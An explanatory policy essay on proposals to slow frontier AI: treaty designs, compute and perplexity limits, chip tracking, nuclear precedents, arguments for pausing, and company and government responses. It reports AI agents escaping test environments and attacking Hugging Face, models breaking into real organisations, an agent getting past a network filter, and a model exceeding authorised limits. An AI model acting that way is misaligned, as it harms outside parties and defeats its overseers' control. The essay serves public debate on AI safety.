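The strongest criticism of Plan A, made in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that it holds back software from about 2030 but lets total computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, companies could use all those chips for AI research. The essay calculates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). Both figures assume that 100 times as many chips make research about 25 times as fast.

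A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that computing power is not the only input. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten the week. This makes the figure of less than a day hard to believe, but a much smaller acceleration would still be dangerous. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that more computing power is useful while countries cooperate, and that the amount of safety work matters more than the length of the delay. Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. This would work only if governments acted very quickly in a crisis.

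Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. This is a significant gap because the ceiling rises only if both countries agree that raising it is safe. Inspectors can count chips, but the evidence that a model is aligned may be ambiguous, and a government that wants to go faster may interpret it too generously.

### Pacing American companies first

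An agreement with China could take years to negotiate. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest what the American government could require of its own companies in the meantime. They are confident that strict limits would be right by the time companies have an automated coder, but disagree about whether to impose them sooner. Auditors with wide access to the companies would enforce the rules.

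The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could impose by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. A longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. The proposal assumes that this research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of computing power.

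An alternative rule would ban companies from using a model in AI research until nine months after it finished training. Companies could offer a model completed in January to customers immediately but could not use it to help build its successor until October. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research and a large effect if self-improvement were very fast, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion is coming would have less reason to oppose it.

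The authors would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow 1% a month. In the authors' example, the limit reduces the overall chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, so staying at 40% over a transition of two and a half years would require a limit of just under 0.6%. The authors call such a threshold enormously high. A risk limit also relies on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and a government could use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power leave less room for such abuse, but most of the extra time they gain comes early, when models are least dangerous.

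### OpenAI's measure of progress

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of threshold on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens:

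log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

A lower score means better predictions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model that scores 0.7 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

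Developers could get around a cap on computing power by using a better pretraining algorithm, but they could not get around this limit that way, because a better algorithm lowers the score. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* made the similar point that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power.

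But scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one company splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. If the first model scores 0.80, the second scores 0.65. A shared test that measured predictions per character would solve this. Perplexity would still miss improvements made after pretraining, such as learning to reason step by step, a limitation Pachocki acknowledges.

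Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. They also worry that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never writes the letter "z" would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable, and subtler tricks would be harder to catch. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then jump ahead if the limit ended. Larsen et al. still support the proposal because it would set a standard that others could strengthen, and they would add limits on algorithmic research.

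So far the proposal mainly offers a unit of measurement, since Pachocki named no initial limit, starting date or adjudicator. In a follow-up on 30 November, OpenAI said the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

| Design | Threshold | Who enforces it | What ends it | Intended length |
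|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² | US–China council and a technical body | Confidence that superintelligence can be safe | Potentially decades |
| Plan A | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together | American and Chinese auditors | Near-certainty that AI is aligned | Until about 2040 |
| Pacing US developers | For example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety | US government, through auditors | An international deal, or China about to overtake | About a year without China |
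| OpenAI's common limits | A perplexity score, not yet chosen | Not specified | Better monitoring, followed by a new limit | Not specified |

### Hidden chips, open models and theft

Millions of chips would already be in use when any agreement began. Most are in enormous data centres, and governments could trace many of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of all chips this way, leaving 15,000 missing for every million a country owned. If the missing chips were all H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about two days, but a run of 10²⁷ would take them more than five years. A secret project of this size would therefore undermine MIRI's cap but pose much less of a threat to a higher one.

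The AI Futures Project calculates that such a secret project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage. The project would start with about 1.5% of the country's chips. If better algorithms tripled its efficiency each year, it would match the country's starting capacity in under four years. The estimate therefore depends on the researchers progressing much more slowly than that or needing far more than that capacity. The limits on research and the difficulty of recruiting good scientists in secret would slow their progress. Chip failures would slow it only a little, since losing 10% of the chips each year is small compared with a threefold gain in efficiency.

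Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a different problem because nobody can recall them. Several of the best are Chinese, and Chinese models in general are not far behind the best American ones. Lifland and colleagues put the gap at 4–8 months, while Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. The gap is small partly because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. If the United States stopped alone, they would lose this help, and Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months.

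A treaty that covered both countries could prevent the release of stronger open models, but people could keep improving the ones they had. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training addresses this, though a group with 16 H100s could reach it in about six months. The danger would depend on how capable the best open model was when the agreement began, which is an argument for acting early.

Theft could also undo a slowdown. A model's weights might take up a few terabytes and fit on a few portable drives. Lifland and colleagues say American companies are far from being able to stop a foreign government from stealing them, so racing ahead could give China the same model almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security might therefore increase the American lead. Plan A would limit network connections so severely that copying the weights would take decades. For a two-terabyte file,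 making the copy take 20 years means capping the connection at about 25 kilobits a second, slower than a 1990s modem. That might be enough to send reports to researchers, but not to serve millions of customers.

### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear agreements are the usual model for controlling AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers equivalents for AI, which would assure governments that nobody was secretly conducting unsafe training runs.

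The START treaties show that rivals can inspect each other's most sensitive weapons. START took effect in 1994. Its successor, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Apart from a short gap between the two treaties, the arrangement lasted about three decades, longer than Plan A would need.

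Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI in two respects. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1945, so a limit on uranium stays useful. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given model falls by a factor of 243 in five years, and a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective. Missiles also have few other uses, whereas companies want AI chips for thousands of ordinary products.

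The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed much faster. Iran accepted limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on the number of machines that could produce more, in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give other countries time to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in May 2018, just over two years after the limits took effect. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

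Inspections therefore cannot save an agreement that one side no longer wants. How quickly that side can resume the banned work depends on how much capacity the agreement left in place. Iran took years to install machines and enrich uranium again, but an AI company that had kept its chips and a store of unused algorithms could start a forbidden training run the same week.

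## The case for and against slowing, and what has been tried

Whether governments and companies would want such an agreement depends on the argument for slowing, which usually has four premises:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years if nobody slows development.
2. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make it safe.
3. A serious mistake with it could be permanent.
4. Extra time would make such a mistake less likely.

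Developers should therefore slow down until they know how to build it safely. The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that slowing down would do less harm than it prevents.

### Who rejects which premise

Few informed opponents deny the first premise outright, because it claims only that superintelligence "may" come soon. Erdil told Patel that he gives a software-driven intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years but still thinks it is too early to pause. One exception is the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, who sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and worries instead about the people who control the software.

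The best evidence for the second premise is an incident from July 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nobody had asked them to attack the site. Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Better grading of models' work should help for a few more generations. After that, the hope is that AI itself will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

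Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, rejects the third premise. Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế* reports that he separates real faults, which engineers can trace and fix, from doomsday scenarios whose probabilities have no scientific basis. For the real faults, he recommends isolated test environments and independent checks similar to financial audits. That works as long as people can still make repairs after something goes wrong. Christiano expects that they could not do so with a poorly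 aligned superintelligence. In a September statement quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he said people would permanently lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor side with Huang here, because they expect ordinary safeguards to catch failures while the stakes are low.

In September, Patel challenged the fourth premise by asking "pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could even raise the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says this was a good question in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares trying to fix their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models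 about what can go wrong that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

If stronger models teach researchers more, the best time to stop is just before the models become dangerous, but nobody can identify that point in advance. Christiano prefers to stop early because he thinks slowing down during an intelligence explosion would be much harder. Häggström (2026) explains in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that by then other countries could steal the models or the methods behind them, so a company that discovered it had built something uncontrollable could no longer stop the technology by stopping its own work.

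Some people support a pause without accepting most of these premises. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who will soon join Harvard as a public policy professor, is relatively unworried about extinction. He told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he backs a pause because a handful of companies could gain too much power. He would also halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals, though most supporters of a pause consider that research the main use of the extra time.

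### What slowing could cost

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he also gives one of the strongest reasons not to. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about six million preventable deaths.

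Slowing frontier AI development would probably delay those benefits by less than the length of the slowdown. People could keep using existing models, and much of the wait for a new treatment comes from trials and from hospitals' slow adoption of new tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. A strict cap on training would cause a larger loss, because it could also stop researchers from building new medical models.

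Another objection is that if careful developers stopped, reckless ones would still build superintelligence. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. Amodei applies the argument to countries, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

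Because China could steal any lead, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei underestimates the American lead and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. If they are right, the United States would risk less by slowing down briefly, but a long slowdown would still need China's agreement.

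Amodei's plan makes that agreement harder to reach because it combines talks with tighter chip controls. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times, which called the first essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about timing, both told Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

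Yann LeCun's objection, as he told TVW, is that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will filter nearly everything people read. Large companies can afford to comply with safety rules that would ruin small ones. Inc. Russia reports that even Altman has said some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for leaving the technology to a few firms.

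This objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, counts more against licences than against a cap that covers every developer. Without a slowdown, power would also become concentrated if the first company to automate its research pulled far ahead of everyone else.

A slowdown could also end in the sudden jump that Forethought fears under Plan A, if companies used all their stored chips and ideas at once. Christiano's pause would reduce this danger by stopping work on algorithms. Altman and Brockman would raise the limits in steps, each time requiring developers to show that their safeguards were good enough. Neither proposal deals with the growing stock of chips, so the danger would remain if an agreement collapsed suddenly.

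Finally, the forecasts may be wrong. Huang points to earlier warnings that did not come true on schedule, such as the prediction that AI would replace radiologists. A government that halted an industry because of a bad forecast would have done harm for no benefit, and fewer people would believe the next warning.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, replies that a forecast is not a guarantee, and that plans should also work if events come later. If 2027 is quiet, he thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. This is a good defence of acting under uncertainty, but it supports reversible measures more strongly than permanent ones.

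### An illustration of how timing changes the verdict

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the chance of early arrival. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units, and a slowdown costs 2 units in delayed benefits whatever happens. Suppose also that the slowdown helps only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived early, in which case it lowers the chance of catastrophe by a certain number of percentage points. Then:

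net gain = chance of early arrival × reduction in risk × 100 − 2

| Chance of early arrival | Risk falls by 10 points | By 5 points | By 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1.9 |
| 20% (about Erdil's figure) | 0 | −1 | −1.6 |
| 50% (a little below Kokotajlo's) | +3 | +0.5 | −1 |

A slowdown that cuts the risk by 10 percentage points breaks even at Erdil's probability and is clearly worthwhile at Kokotajlo's. One that cuts it by only 2 points is a mistake even at a probability of 50%. Patel's question about what people would do with the extra time is therefore as important as the arrival date.

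The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might put the harm at 1,000 units instead of 100, and a 10-point reduction in risk would then justify the slowdown even if the chance of early arrival were only 2%. But if slowing gave the lead to a more reckless developer, the risk would rise, and slowing would look worse the sooner superintelligence was due. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo can therefore both expect superintelligence soon and want opposite policies.

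### Letters, statements and an essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman complained that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company the same year.

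A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and the Pope's AI adviser among the statement's supporters, and reports that Congressman Don Beyer endorsed it. The statement appealed to people who agree on little else, but it had no visible effect on AI companies.

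Inc. Russia reports that 1,178 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary. This is a much weaker demand than a call for a pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it.

Then on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published his first essay four days later. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

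Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies permanently admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step needs government help, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like illegal collusion. Altman had already named this as one of the main difficulties.

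Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk's support was weaker than his "Dario is right" suggested. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not slow self-improvement.

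The calls became more urgent in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also wrote that month that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He called for "meaningfully different actions" from the current path but did not name any. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta's own work nor asked the government to intervene. Fithian instead proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China.

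### What the companies have actually paused

| Company and date | What it paused | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | The same attack | Unclear |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
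| OpenAI, late September | Most training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter | Probably two months at most |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Amodei's second essay | At least six weeks |

The August details come from the companies' own accounts. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the network filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

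These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work for weeks and survive, and that companies act faster after an embarrassing failure than after a letter. But each company made the decision alone, stopped only part of its work, and chose when to start again. No pause so far has tested whether all the leading companies could stop together, or whether one of them would stay paused for a year while its rivals took its customers.

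Some reports made the latest delay sound larger than it was. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described Anthropic as "halting development" of its most advanced models, but Phillips reports only a delay to pretraining. Even if Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks, then worked at the doubled pace that METR estimated for the rest of the year, it would still make about 92 weeks' worth of progress at its old rate.

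Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Lifland and colleagues suggest the same kind of rule for American companies, but with a wait of nine months, about 20 times as long. Two weeks might be enough to find an obvious fault in a model, but it would barely slow the research.

The promise to admit outside evaluators has had mixed results. Anthropic says it has begun working with them. Mowshowitz thinks that the commitment was excellent, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything an employee could see, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. The redactions in METR's report, which was separate from this commitment, reflect the same conflict between access and secrecy. ETV Bharat points out that Amodei published his call to slow down during METR's assessment.

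### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Huang thinks the AI leaders who warn of disaster "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). One possible motive is to attract investors, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to go public while Amodei wrote. Another possible motive is to keep out new competitors through safety rules. In January Huang asked why technology leaders were talking to governments about regulations that would "suffocate startups" (TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop*). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has said that open Chinese models could undermine the leading laboratories' business, according to Inc. Russia. If he is right, those laboratories have a commercial reason to want such models restricted.

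In *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026), Samrat X and Sharma reply that AI may still be dangerous even if AI bosses are trying to fool everyone. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount a warning that rests only on someone's word, but METR's measurements and the break-in at Hugging Face do not depend on Amodei's honesty. Some of those giving warnings also have less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested.

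Some of Amodei's proposals are also hard to explain by self-interest. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and he says obeying safety laws should not protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for both that law and immunity from such lawsuits.

Huang also has an interest in the outcome, since a slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that in August he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. A few weeks later he told CBS that there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its chief executive's writing. Anthropic's delay therefore counts in its favour, though it is a small sacrifice.

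### Trump, China and Congress

President Trump rejected Amodei's call within days, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he phoned Huang during a conference and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. Huang wants the United States to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though he says Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product (The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Huang has unusual support in the White House. Mowshowitz reports that Trump intervened in November to have Huang reinstated at Nvidia after the market fell sharply.

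Trump prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord's measures might reveal a dangerous project earlier, but they would not limit how fast a company develops its models.

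The talks with China are also at an early stage. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular discussions, with another exchange due by November. The Americans call this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its official statement. The reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is also a plausible first step towards a treaty, but neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

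In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders by mid-September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet department to oversee the technology (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

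On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. He conceded that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he "would be rather safe than sorry". People who fear a Chinese lead would dispute his assumption that slowing is the safe choice. He cited polling in which 81% of Americans said Congress was doing too little to regulate AI and 70% opposed AI data centres in their own communities (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of support for his bill, because people can object to one over noise or electricity prices without having a view on superintelligence.

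Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will have a majority, but overriding a veto by Trump would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so many Republicans would have to vote for the bill.
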